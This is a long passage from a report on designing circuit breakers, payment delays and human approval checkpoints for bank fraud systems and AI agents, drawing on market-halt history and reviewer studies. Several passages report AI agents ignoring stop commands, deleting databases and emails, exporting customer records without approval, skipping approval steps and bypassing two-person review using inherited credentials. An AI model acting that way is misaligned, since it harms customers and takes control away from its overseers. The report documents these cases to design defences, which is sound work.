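A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or stops a class of actions when a measured quantity passes a limit. Software engineers use circuit breakers to stop programs from calling a service that keeps failing, and stock exchanges use them to pause trading when prices move too fast. A circuit breaker can also cap the number of customers affected by a faulty rule for freezes. Such a rule can impose hundreds of freezes in an hour, and repairing each mistaken freeze takes several careful steps.

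### Closed, open and half-open

The software version takes its terms from electrical switches, so "closed" means that actions can flow and "open" means that they can't.

| State | What the breaker does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Lets every action through and counts them | The count reaches the limit, and the breaker opens |
| Open | Blocks or holds every action of that kind | A set time passes, or an employee allows a test, and the breaker becomes half-open |
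| Half-open | Lets a few test actions through and holds the rest | If the tests succeed, the breaker closes. If one fails, it opens again, usually for longer |

The half-open state exists because the fault may outlast the wait. If the breaker went straight from open to closed, a remaining fault would affect another batch of customers before the count reached the limit again.

In ordinary software a test takes milliseconds, because the failing service either answers or doesn't. A bank can't tell that quickly whether a freeze was right, so an employee has to review each test case, preferably before the freeze takes effect. The bank also needs enough test cases. If it has only partly repaired a faulty rule, and the fault still causes one in five of its freezes, then ten test cases will include no wrongful freeze about 11% of the time, and the breaker will close too early. With 20 test cases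 the chance is about 1%.

The breaker should be fixed code that never waits for a language model. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none describes a way to halt trading without first querying the model. TradingAgents, the most widely used of them, took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. If a breaker were only an instruction to the model, an agent this slow could keep acting for minutes after passing the limit.

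### A limit of 65 restrictions an hour

Suppose a bank's software restricts 40 accounts an hour on average. If the restrictions are independent, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean, here about 6.3. The bank sets the limit at 65 restrictions in any rolling 60 minutes, about four standard deviations above the mean.

At noon a faulty rule goes live and raises the rate to 400 an hour. After *t* minutes, the rolling hour contains 60 − *t* minutes at the old rate and *t* minutes at the new one, so the expected count is

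40(60 − *t*)/60 + 400*t*/60 = 40 + 6*t*.

This reaches 65 after about 4.2 minutes. By then the software has imposed about 28 restrictions since noon, three of which would have happened anyway. Without the breaker, a fault that staff noticed at one o'clock would have restricted 360 extra accounts.

The 25 extra restrictions are the limit minus the normal count. A fault ten times as fast would trip the breaker in under half a minute, but still after about 25 extra restrictions. The bank's choice of limit therefore determines how many customers a sudden fault can hurt before the breaker stops it.

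Slow faults can do more damage. If a rule added only ten mistaken restrictions an hour, the average count would rise to 50 and would take around half a day to reach 65 by chance. By then, more than 100 customers would have lost access. A second breaker that counts restrictions over 24 hours helps with such faults. The daily count averages 960 with a standard deviation of 31, so a limit of 1,085 is also about four standard deviations above the mean. This limit allows a lasting rise of only 13%, compared with 63% for the hourly limit.

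The bank still needs the hourly breaker for sudden faults. Acting early may also influence what other agents do next, since early commitments were associated with better outcomes in the FRAIL bank-run games.

### Why real breakers trip more often

In the example, a limit of 65, four standard deviations above the mean, would trip the breaker falsely about once a month. Any given hour has only about a 1 in 5,800 chance of reaching 65 when nothing is wrong, but a rolling count can cross the limit at any minute.

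A breaker set at 65 restrictions an hour would trip far more often if restrictions came in clusters, as they usually do. One stolen list of card numbers can lead to restrictions on many customers within minutes, and one customer's failed payment can lead to restrictions on several accounts. Suppose the 40 restrictions expected each hour arrive as ten groups of four on average. The mean is still 40, but the standard deviation doubles to 4 × √10, or about 12.6, so 65 is only two standard deviations above the mean. About one hour in 37 would reach the limit with nothing wrong.

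| How restrictions arrive | Limit | False trips | Time to catch the fault | Restrictions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 65 | About one a month | 4.2 minutes | 28 |
| In groups of four | 65 | One or two a day | 4.2 minutes | 28 |
| In groups of four | 91 | About one every three weeks | 8.5 minutes | 57 |

Staff who saw one or two false trips a day would probably start resetting the breaker without checking for a fault. Raising the limit to 91 solves that problem, but a real fault then reaches twice as many customers.

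Wang and Saxena saw the same effect in their simulated stock market. Their breaker froze new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell unusually far within 60 seconds. The table shows how often this happened at different limits in a calm hour with 400 agents.

| Model behind the agents | Halts per calm hour at three standard deviations | At five standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.6 | 0.2 |
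| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Raising the circuit breaker's threshold from three standard deviations to five cut false halts by about two-thirds for DeepSeek and by little more than a third for Gemini. It would have cut them by a factor of thousands if the price had moved in independent, normally distributed steps, but the agents' own trades moved the price.

Instead of using the formula, a bank can replay a year of its own records and choose a limit that activity in ordinary weeks would rarely have reached. It should first remove past faults from the records, or they will be counted as normal activity when the limit is set. It should also set separate limits for busy and quiet times, because a limit that suits a Tuesday night will trip the breaker on payday.

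### What to count

Counting restrictions separately for each rule can work better than counting the total. Suppose the bank's 40 hourly restrictions come from eight rules that make five each, and each rule has its own limit of 18. The faulty rule would then reach its limit after about 2.2 minutes and 13 restrictions instead of 28. If events were independent, false trips would occur only about once every three months across all eight rules. The bank would also know which rule to switch off, and the other seven could keep running. A fault in the data that all eight rules use could still leave each rule below its own limit, so the bank should also keep the limit on the total.

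A count also rises with payment volume. If payments triple on Black Friday, restrictions rise from 40 an hour to 120 even though nothing is wrong. Counting restrictions per 1,000 payments avoids this, but the breaker then also needs a minimum number of restrictions. Otherwise, two restrictions among ten payments at four in the morning could trip it.

Neither count shows whether the restrictions are mistaken. The share of restricted customers who later prove their identity is a better measure, but it takes hours or days to arrive and leaves out customers who give up. The bank could use the plain count for a breaker that acts within minutes and the share for a slower one.

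Breakers can also count the actions that follow a single event. The retry limits described earlier do this for one bill, and a similar rule could stop any chain in which one false alert has led to, say, five automated actions.

### What to stop

When a breaker opens, it replaces one risk with another, and the bank has to decide beforehand which it prefers.

| What the breaker stops | What customers gain | What can go wrong instead |
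|---|---|---|
| The whole fraud detector | No false flags | Payments by thieves go through unchecked |
| All outgoing payments | No money leaves by mistake | Rent and loan payments fail |
| All incoming payments | No suspect money arrives | Wages are late, so bills fail |
| Automatic freezes only | They keep access to their money | A thief who controls an account may empty it |
| One agent's new orders | No further mistaken purchases | The owner may miss a purchase they need |

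Stopping automatic freezes makes the most sense for the faulty rule in the example. The detector can keep scoring payments, and the bank can delay suspicious ones individually until staff find the fault.

Even this choice gets worse the longer the breaker stays open. The next table uses amounts from earlier examples, with $145 in fees for each mistaken freeze and $1,400 for each account a thief empties. It assumes that 15% of ordinary freezes are correct, that every mistaken freeze lasts long enough to cause the full fees, and that the bank never delays payments instead of freezing accounts.

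| Freezes stopped for | Mistaken freezes avoided | Fees avoided | Thefts let through | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours during the fault | 788 | $114,260 | 12 | $16,800 |
| 24 hours after the repair | 816 | $118,320 | 144 | $201,600 |

During the fault, the open breaker prevents far more harm than it allows. After the repair, each further day the breaker stays open costs about $83,000 more than it saves. These amounts are rough. Still, a bank that carefully plans when to trip a breaker but leaves the restart to whoever is on duty could lose most of the benefit.

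A breaker that stops the fraud detector also gives thieves a reason to trip it. Someone with a few dozen stolen cards could make obviously suspicious payments until the breaker tripped, then use the best cards while the detector was off. The bank can reduce this risk by switching to a simple fixed rule when the detector stops, such as delaying any payment above $500 to a new recipient.

A manual for night staff should state which payments continue and which stop, because an instruction to "fail open" could lead them to do the opposite of what its author wanted. Security engineers say a system "fails open" when it breaks down and lets everything through, but an open circuit breaker blocks everything.

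Stopping an agent may also leave other programs running. Wang and Saxena recommend freezing new orders and cancelling non-essential pending ones. Reid and colleagues warn that when a supervising agent stops, the agents it started may keep running unnoticed. They recommend passing the stop signal down to all of them and giving each a time limit in case the signal doesn't arrive.

### How a pause can start a chain

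A breaker on payments can start the kind of chain it is meant to prevent. If it returns direct debits unpaid, customers will face the same fees as after a freeze. The bank should therefore hold the debits, report them as in progress and pay them later the same day.

Restarting causes a second problem. If a bank handles 3,000 payments an hour and pauses for two hours, 6,000 payments will be waiting. A system that can process 4,000 an hour needs six hours to clear them, because new payments keep arriving. Releasing all 6,000 at once could overload the system or trip another breaker. It is safer to release them gradually, starting with the bills due soonest, and to ask customers whether they still want purchases that have become out of date.

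The order of these steps can matter as much as their speed. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market of software traders with stop-losses. Price limits, which forbid trades beyond a certain price, and circuit breakers, which halt trading, prevented falls about equally well when they had the same settings. But if the market updated the lowest permitted price before old sell orders had expired, more sell orders accumulated at various prices. A bank should likewise deal with held payments before it resets the count and lets new ones build up.

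### What halts have done in stock markets

Stock exchanges have far more experience with circuit breakers than banks do, and the breakers' record there is mixed. After the crash of October 1987, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the three main American exchanges agreed to install them. *Critical Market Crashes* gives arguments for and against them. A halt gives brokers time to contact clients and collect money or new instructions. It also shows that a market can absorb only so much selling at once. But traders may rush to sell if they expect a halt, and those who can't sell are stuck with shares they no longer want. In 1987, some of the largest losses were in France, Switzerland and Israel, which already had strict breakers. That doesn't show that the breakers caused the losses, because countries with unstable markets may have been more likely to adopt them.

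US exchanges now also pause trading in individual securities under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. According to Wang and Saxena, a large stock's price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

On 24 August 2015, after US markets opened sharply lower, this system paused trading 1,278 times. *Equity Market Volatility*, a research note by SEC staff, examines these pauses and the delayed opening of many shares that morning. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded products, which are mainly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 327 of these products accounted for 1,058 pauses, an average of more than three each. Five-minute pauses were often too short to resolve whatever had caused them.

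Another safeguard, the New York Stock Exchange's own protections against a sell-off, had contributed to the problem by keeping nearly half of the underlying shares from trading at the opening. A fund's value depends on the shares it owns, and InvestmentNews reports that without prices for those shares the funds fell rapidly, which set off the pauses. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said afterwards that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

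The delayed openings can't explain everything, though. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, although all the shares listed on Nasdaq opened on time. And 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause.

China's market-wide breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese shares, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The index fell past both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed about half an hour after it opened. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day.

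The two limits were probably too close together. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of only about two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had a strong reason to do so at once. But prices might have fallen on those days anyway, and two days are too few to measure how much the breaker added to the decline.

### Do traders rush before a halt?

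Economists call this rush the magnet effect, because the limit seems to pull the price towards it. In the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's theory, traders who expect a halt sell earlier and accept worse prices, which makes the price swing more. Trading may instead calm down as the price nears the limit, which is called a cooling-off effect.

*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) found no consensus in earlier research about which effect is stronger. One study of US Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to move back from the limit, while a study of Korean shares found a magnet effect.

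Even studies of Chinese shares disagree about the magnet effect. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) found that the longer a stock remained hard to trade, the larger the peak volume of offers to sell it, which it presents as confirmation of the effect. But bad news could make people offer more shares for sale even without a limit, so this evidence is indirect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reached the opposite conclusion. It also estimated that hurried trades made up 20% to 40% of trades on days when a stock hit its limit, and a larger share of the volume.

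Whether traders rush to trade before a halt probably depends on the breaker's design, since being shut out for the rest of the day is worse than being shut out for five minutes. The 2015 and 2018 studies cover limits on single stocks, so they provide little evidence about a market-wide closure like China's.

### Lessons for consumer payments

August 2015 is the most useful example for a bank because it shows what can happen when one part of a linked system stops and the rest keeps going. A bank would make the same mistake if it paused incoming transfers but let direct debits continue. Customers waiting for their wages would run short, and their bill payments would fail. A breaker that stops incoming transfers should also hold the debits that depend on them, or the bank should cover those debits until the transfers resume.

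China's experience is a reason to leave enough room between a restart and the next trip. If the bank in the earlier example reopened its breaker's gate while the rolling hour still contained 65 restrictions, the next restriction would trip it again. The count should restart from zero, and the half-open state should limit the damage while the new count builds up.

A third lesson is that a circuit breaker can miss a sell-off if its baseline falls along with the price. In 300 simulated runs in which Wang and Saxena released a fake headline, Limit Up-Limit Down never paused trading. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell too, and the price never stayed at the boundary long enough to trigger a pause. The system did better in a steeper crash that started outside the agents, where pauses reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9% with 400 DeepSeek agents. With no agents,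 the fall was 9.2%.

A bank that compares each hour with the hours just before it would have the same blind spot. Suppose the breaker trips when hourly restrictions exceed 1.6 times their average over the previous six hours, and a fault raises them by 10% every hour. Each hour's count would be only about 1.4 times that average, so the breaker would never trip, even though the software would be restricting almost 400 accounts an hour after a day. A fixed limit of 65 an hour would catch the same fault in about five hours.

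The magnet effect matters less for a breaker on restrictions, because customers can't see how many accounts the bank has restricted that hour and would gain nothing by having theirs restricted sooner. It could matter a great deal for a breaker on withdrawals. If customers' agents learned that the bank would stop withdrawals at a certain total, each would have a reason to withdraw first. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the trigger conditions from agents that share a resource, so that the agents can't exploit them. The bank can keep its limit secret and still tell customers promptly when a pause has begun and when it should end.

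Waiting also affects people differently in the two settings. When Wang and Saxena simulated true bad news that cut a stock's value by 8%, uncontrolled agents oversold, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held their shares. With a breaker and limits on losses, the price settled within 0.1% of the stock's new value, and many owners were better off because their agents had to wait. Someone whose rent is due gains nothing from a pause, and the landlord charges the same late fee whether the payment failed because of fraud, a faulty rule or a safeguard.

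### Breakers and delays for agents

Two proposals would extend circuit breakers to large groups of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how groups of specialised agents might together become as capable as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any task people routinely perform. The paper proposes keeping such agents in a controlled market and watching it for signs of trouble, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of the resources.

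The response would grow with the danger. At first the market would charge particular agents more for each transaction or limit how often they could act. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity. Every halt would start an investigation, and full activity could resume only after investigators had found out what went wrong and, if necessary, contained it. This restart rule is stricter than the half-open state, which can test for recovery on a timer. It suits faults that nobody understands, but in payments, customers' bills could come due during the investigation.

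The Gradient Institute's report, by Reid and colleagues, proposes breakers at two levels. A company would limit how often each of its agents acts, how much it spends in total and how often it uses its tools. The operator of a shared market would watch for many agents doing the same thing at once and slow or pause them. Their example is a group of shopping agents that all switch to an insurer or energy supplier that cuts its price. The sudden demand leads the supplier to raise its price, and the agents all switch to another supplier.

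The report also suggests dampening such swings with mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. A delay gives people and other programs time to respond, and it works even if nobody has yet noticed a problem. A related proposal is a clearance period in which a customer could cancel a purchase before it became final. That would be particularly valuable for instant transfers, which a bank can't reverse by itself.

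Neither work reports a test of these controls. Tomašev and colleagues describe how a future market might work, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that suitable limits for individual agents are hard to determine. It is also unsettled who may halt another company's agent.

Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market is the closest thing to a test. Their ten-minute freeze reduced the average fall after a fake headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. They also varied how often the agents made decisions and how they placed orders, but didn't test mandatory delays.

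| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 agents decide every 240 seconds | An outside crash deepens from 9.2% to 17.3% |
| They decide every 120 seconds | It deepens to 24.6% |
| They decide every 60 seconds | It deepens to 35.9% |
| 200 agents each sell everything in one order | A fake headline crashes the market in 87% to 93% of runs |
| They split each sale into two orders | 13% to 17% of runs |
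| They split each sale into four orders | No runs |

Slower and smaller actions therefore helped, which indirectly supports using delays and limits on how often agents may act. But with 400 agents or more, the fake headline crashed the market in every run, even when the agents split their sales.

Delaying every order by the same amount might help less than these results suggest, because orders sent together would still arrive together unless someone intervened during the pause. Random delays would spread the orders out, as they do with retried payments.

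Conventional trading software already faces stricter rules than most of these agents do. US brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and the European Union requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Banks appear less prepared for their own AI systems. In a Wolters Kluwer survey that Wang and Saxena cite, 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut off their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

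Payment delays would need exceptions that stock market delays don't. Holding an order for a $200 coat for ten minutes would rarely bother the agent's owner, but the same delay could cost them a $50 late fee if the agent was paying rent just before the deadline. A delay should therefore depend on when the payment is due as well as how unusual it looks.

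## Placing human checkpoints

A human checkpoint makes an action wait until someone decides on it, whereas a delay only gives people time to step in. Each checkpoint takes up someone's attention, so a company has to choose which actions should have one.

### Four tests

Where to place a human checkpoint depends on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone can undo it, how uncertain the decision is, and how many other systems will act on the result. The table applies these tests to four actions. The last is a report to a fraud register, a shared list of suspected fraudsters that banks check before opening accounts.

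| Action | Possible loss | Can anyone undo it? | Uncertainty | Systems that act on it | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's $30 purchase from an approved shop | $30 | Usually, by a return | Low, if it fits the customer's limits | Few | None, but tell the customer |
| A freeze | Fees, and no money for food | Access yes, missed bills no | High, if 15% of alerts are right | Direct debits, billing software, agents | An employee decides before the freeze or within hours |
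| Taking back a $200 provisional credit | $200, plus fees | Yes, but not its effects on bills | Moderate, if an agent placed the order | Direct debits, agents | An employee checks which bills are due and warns the customer first |
| A report to a fraud register | Refusal by other banks | Only if every bank that read it corrects its records | Varies | Potentially every member bank | An employee decides after hearing from the customer |

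A rough calculation with illustrative figures supports the first two rows. At $40 an hour, a six-minute review costs $4. If one in 20 of the agent's $30 purchases is wrong and the whole $30 is lost each time, a perfect reviewer would save only $1.50 per purchase. If an alert is right 15% of the time, an automatic freeze costs innocent customers an average of about $123 (85% of the $145 in fees from the two-coat example), so even a mediocre reviewer may be worth $4.

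Small purchases still need a limit on their total, because 100 of them at $30 each cost $3,000. They also need the user's permission. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent bought a dozen for about $31. He had never agreed to buy anything, so fixed code could have refused the order without consulting him.

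The fraud register fails the last test most clearly. A bank can delete its own entry in seconds, but another bank may already have refused the customer an account because of it. That refusal may then count against the customer elsewhere.

### The customer, the reviewer and the operator

The "human in the loop" may be a customer who approves a payment, a bank employee who reviews a flag or an operator who can stop a whole system. These people make different decisions, though companies often use the term as if they were interchangeable.

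| Person | What they decide | What they must see | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whether they want this payment | The item, total and recipient, their original instruction, and any unfinished order for the same thing | Refuse it and stop the agent from trying again |
| Bank employee | Whether a flag is right, and which restriction fits | The reason for the flag, the account's history and the bills due soon | Clear the flag, choose a narrower restriction or call the customer |
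| Operator | Whether a system should keep running | Actions per rule, recent software changes and the length of the review queue | Switch off one rule or agent, hold its pending actions and restart it gradually |

The customer, the bank employee and the operator can't do one another's jobs. A customer who approves a coat with a fingerprint doesn't know that the purchase will look like theft to the bank. An employee who looks at one frozen account can't see that the same rule froze 400 others that hour. The operator can see all 400 but can't tell which of those customers really made the purchase.

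A reviewer also needs more options than "fraud" and "not fraud", because otherwise a correct flag can lead to an unnecessarily broad freeze, as at Wells Fargo.

The operator's stop control must work even if the agent ignores instructions. Wang and colleagues describe a safety director at Meta who watched an agent delete emails from her inbox. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, and the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer and ended the program. In a payment system, the equivalent of ending the program is revoking the agent's signing key or payment token, which works whatever the model does next.

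### When a person arrives too late

Wang and colleagues classified 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures into 12 kinds, and an incident could belong to more than one. The incidents involved chatbots as well as agents that act by themselves. Three of the kinds concern people who had noticed a problem but couldn't prevent or repair the harm.

| What went wrong | Incidents | With highly autonomous agents |
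|---|---|---|
| The failure was visible, but nobody had time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop or take over, and failed | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody could repair the harm effectively | 42 | 20 |

Highly autonomous agents account for about a third of all incidents but 90% of those in the first row. These counts show where a checkpoint has to go, but not how often such failures happen, because the databases contain only what journalists and others chose to report. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent at a financial services firm exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration. No one had to approve the export, and the firm's log recorded it only after the data had left. An alert sent at the same moment as an instant transfer would also come too late to stop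 it.

A company can have an approval step and still not be protected by it. Wang and colleagues list four ways this happens:

- The agent skips the step, as some of Rupawalla's simulated banking agents did.
- The step doesn't cover the one action that matters.
- The agent inherits the approver's authority. Amazon's coding agent Kiro took over an engineer's access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and put a cloud service in mainland China out of action for about 13 hours.
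- The approver stops paying attention.

Fixed code can prevent the first three. It can refuse any payment that lacks an approval for that exact amount and recipient, and it can reject an approval signed with the agent's own credentials.

Even attentive people may miss the worst failures. In Mittal, Neville and colleagues' *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 experienced users rated failures by agents, and the ones they considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are opinions about described scenarios, so they don't measure how often people overlook such failures.

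### How many reviewers a bank needs

Suppose a bank's software flags 2,000 payments a day and each takes six minutes to review. That is 200 hours of work, which requires about 29 reviewers working seven hours each. If a surge brings ten times as many flags, the bank needs about 286 reviewers. If the cases also get harder and take nine minutes each, it needs about 429.

The 29 reviewers can handle 2,030 flags a day, only 30 more than usually arrive. If 2,300 arrive one Monday, the 270 left over will take nine working days to clear.

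If flags surge tenfold, reviewers end the first day with 17,970 still unreviewed, nearly nine days' work even if no more arrive. In the two-coat example, the landlord added a late fee sooner than that, six days after the freeze. If the reviewers tried to check every flag on the first day, they would have 37 seconds for each.

Human checkpoints tend to fail during a cascade, when they are most needed. A faulty rule that restricts customers also fills the staff's review queue, and customers whose bill payments fail then call the same staff. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of groups of agents. Rule-based software can overload people too. Bank of America called detailed review unmanageable and turned to its filter instead.

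One remedy is a priority queue, which puts the most urgent and harmful cases first. If 1,500 of the 20,000 flags affect accounts with rent or loan payments due the next day, the 29 reviewers can review them in less than a day at the normal six minutes each. This needs no new staff, but the least urgent cases may wait indefinitely, and some will become urgent while they wait.

A time limit with a safe default deals with the cases nobody reaches. Which default is safe depends on the action.

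| Action waiting for a decision | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|
| An agent's order for a coat | Cancel it and tell the owner |
| Rent to a landlord the customer has paid for years | Pay it |
| A large instant transfer to a new recipient | Don't send it, and tell the customer |
| A freeze because of one suspect payment | Leave the account open and keep holding that payment |
| A report to a fraud register | Don't send it |

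In most of these cases the default is whichever choice is easier to correct later. Releasing suspect payments by default, as PixSim does, is dangerous because a thief can flood the queue and wait, but always refusing them would block honest customers' bill payments during a surge.

The third remedy is to send reviewers fewer alerts. If the detector from the start of the report halved its false-positive rate, it would produce 42% fewer alerts, and the bank would need about 17 reviewers instead of 29. A larger share of the remaining alerts would be right, which may also help the reviewers concentrate. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of people who review AI-written code, cites long-known findings that attention declines during long monitoring and that people respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones. But a bank that reduces alerts just by raising its threshold will miss more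 fraud.

When a surge of flags has a single cause, the bank can also avoid reviewing every flag. Suppose 18,000 of the 20,000 flags come from one rule that changed that morning. A reviewer can check a random sample of 20 of them in two hours, and if nearly all are wrong, the operator can switch off the rule and release the affected accounts. Reviewers then have 2,000 flags left, which is a normal day's work.

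Raising fewer flags helps every day, while the other two remedies, a priority queue and safe defaults, matter most in a surge. A bank needs to set the defaults beforehand, because nobody will have time to agree on them once the queue is full.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

Experiments in 2026 gave discouraging results for simple approval prompts, though none tested bank staff. The largest is reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the company's agent and were asked to approve or refuse its commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

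The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They also had nothing personal at stake in the test environment, so people might be more careful with their own bank accounts. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Reviewers were more careful in two smaller studies. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers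 to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Study and method | Reviewers | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary command prompts | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect shown | 20 | 50% | 75.8% |

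People did worst where bad requests were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but it plausibly was, and bad requests are rare in real payments. A bank that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the cases are fraudulent will probably overestimate how well they do. Occasionally adding a known fraudulent case to the ordinary queue would be a better test.

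Reviewers' decisions also depend on what information they are shown. Hossain and colleagues studied requests that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. For example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file that it earlier filled with raw invoices. Reviewers approved 55% of the bad requests when they saw only a short description of the next step, and 32.5% when they saw the full history in chronological order. They approved 24.2% when the same facts were organised around the combined effect, though the difference between these last two figures could be due to chance. Reviewers took a median of 33 seconds with the combined effect, compared with 16 with the short description, and refused legitimate requests slightly more often (14% compared with 8%).

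For the second coat, such a prompt might read: "You asked for one coat. The first shop has not confirmed a cancellation. Approving this may buy a second." Even this design has limits when the evidence spans several steps, as it does in a cascade. Reviewers approved seven of 30 bad requests of that kind, whether they saw the full history or the combined effect.

Letting customers set rules in advance reduced the number of prompts in Yan's study but weakened protection. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the software asked them about, compared with 40% among people whose approval was required for every action. Yan put all the late recruits in the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since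 a traveller can decide that insurance is worth $12. For payments, a firm spending limit is safer than a rule that always asks for approval.

Reviewers' habits seem to change outside experiments too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period. The agents may have improved, in which case some of the extra trust was deserved.

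Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what would happen.

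People review some requests more carefully than others. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run single commands but reject 39% of the plans it submits. Plans are rarer and easier to understand than commands, which suggests asking customers to approve a whole shopping trip once instead of each step.

### The case against checkpoints

A thief can empty an account while a flag waits for human review, and the reviewer may still get it wrong. Michigan's investigators wrongly confirmed thousands of fraud findings. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), people asked to advise on investments endorsed 13.3% of the high-risk fraudulent ones, while language models endorsed almost none. Human review did even worse in Anthropic's figures, where testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed.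 Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

The delay is the easier objection to answer, because the bank can hold the suspect payment while it waits. If the bank fears a thief controls the whole account, it can freeze the account at once and have an employee decide within hours, ideally before a bill falls due, whether to keep it frozen.

Reviewer error is a better argument, and it sets a minimum standard. Suppose that 15% of alerts are right, that a reviewer releases half of the innocent customers in time, and that they also wrongly release one real thief in ten, who then takes $1,400. Compared with freezing every flagged account, the average saving per alert is

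0.85 × 0.5 × $145 − 0.15 × 0.1 × $1,400 − $4,

or about $37. If the reviewer released more than about 27% of real thieves, the checkpoint would cost more than it saved. A bank should therefore measure both kinds of mistake before assuming that its reviewers help.

Reviewers can also learn things the software doesn't know. Anthropic's testers judged a command from its text, which the automated check could also read, but a bank employee can call a customer and ask whether they bought two coats. An employee who sees only the fraud score and has 37 seconds adds little, so when there are few reviewers, it is best to let software clear the easy cases and give people time to investigate the rest.

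### Solely automated decisions under European law

In the European Union, the law limits some of these choices. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This probably covers a freeze that stops someone from paying rent and an entry in a fraud register that leads banks to turn the person away, but not the refusal of a $30 purchase.

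A company may make such a decision automatically only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as an example of what such a law might allow. If a bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the customer give their view, contest the decision and get a person to intervene.

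A bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm every result. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the review must be meaningful and done by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Buying the score from another company may not avoid Article 22 either, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under that article if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover a fraud score.

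However, Article 22 doesn't always require a checkpoint before the action. Under the contract exception, a bank could freeze an account automatically and provide a human reviewer only when the customer objects. That could satisfy the regulation even if the review came too late for the customer to pay rent on time.

The rule may soon loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The law firm Bird & Bird treats this as a minor change in *The data omnibus*, but the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that it would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament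 still had to agree its own position before negotiations could begin, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports, so the existing Article 22 still applied.

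## Stopping a chain that crosses companies

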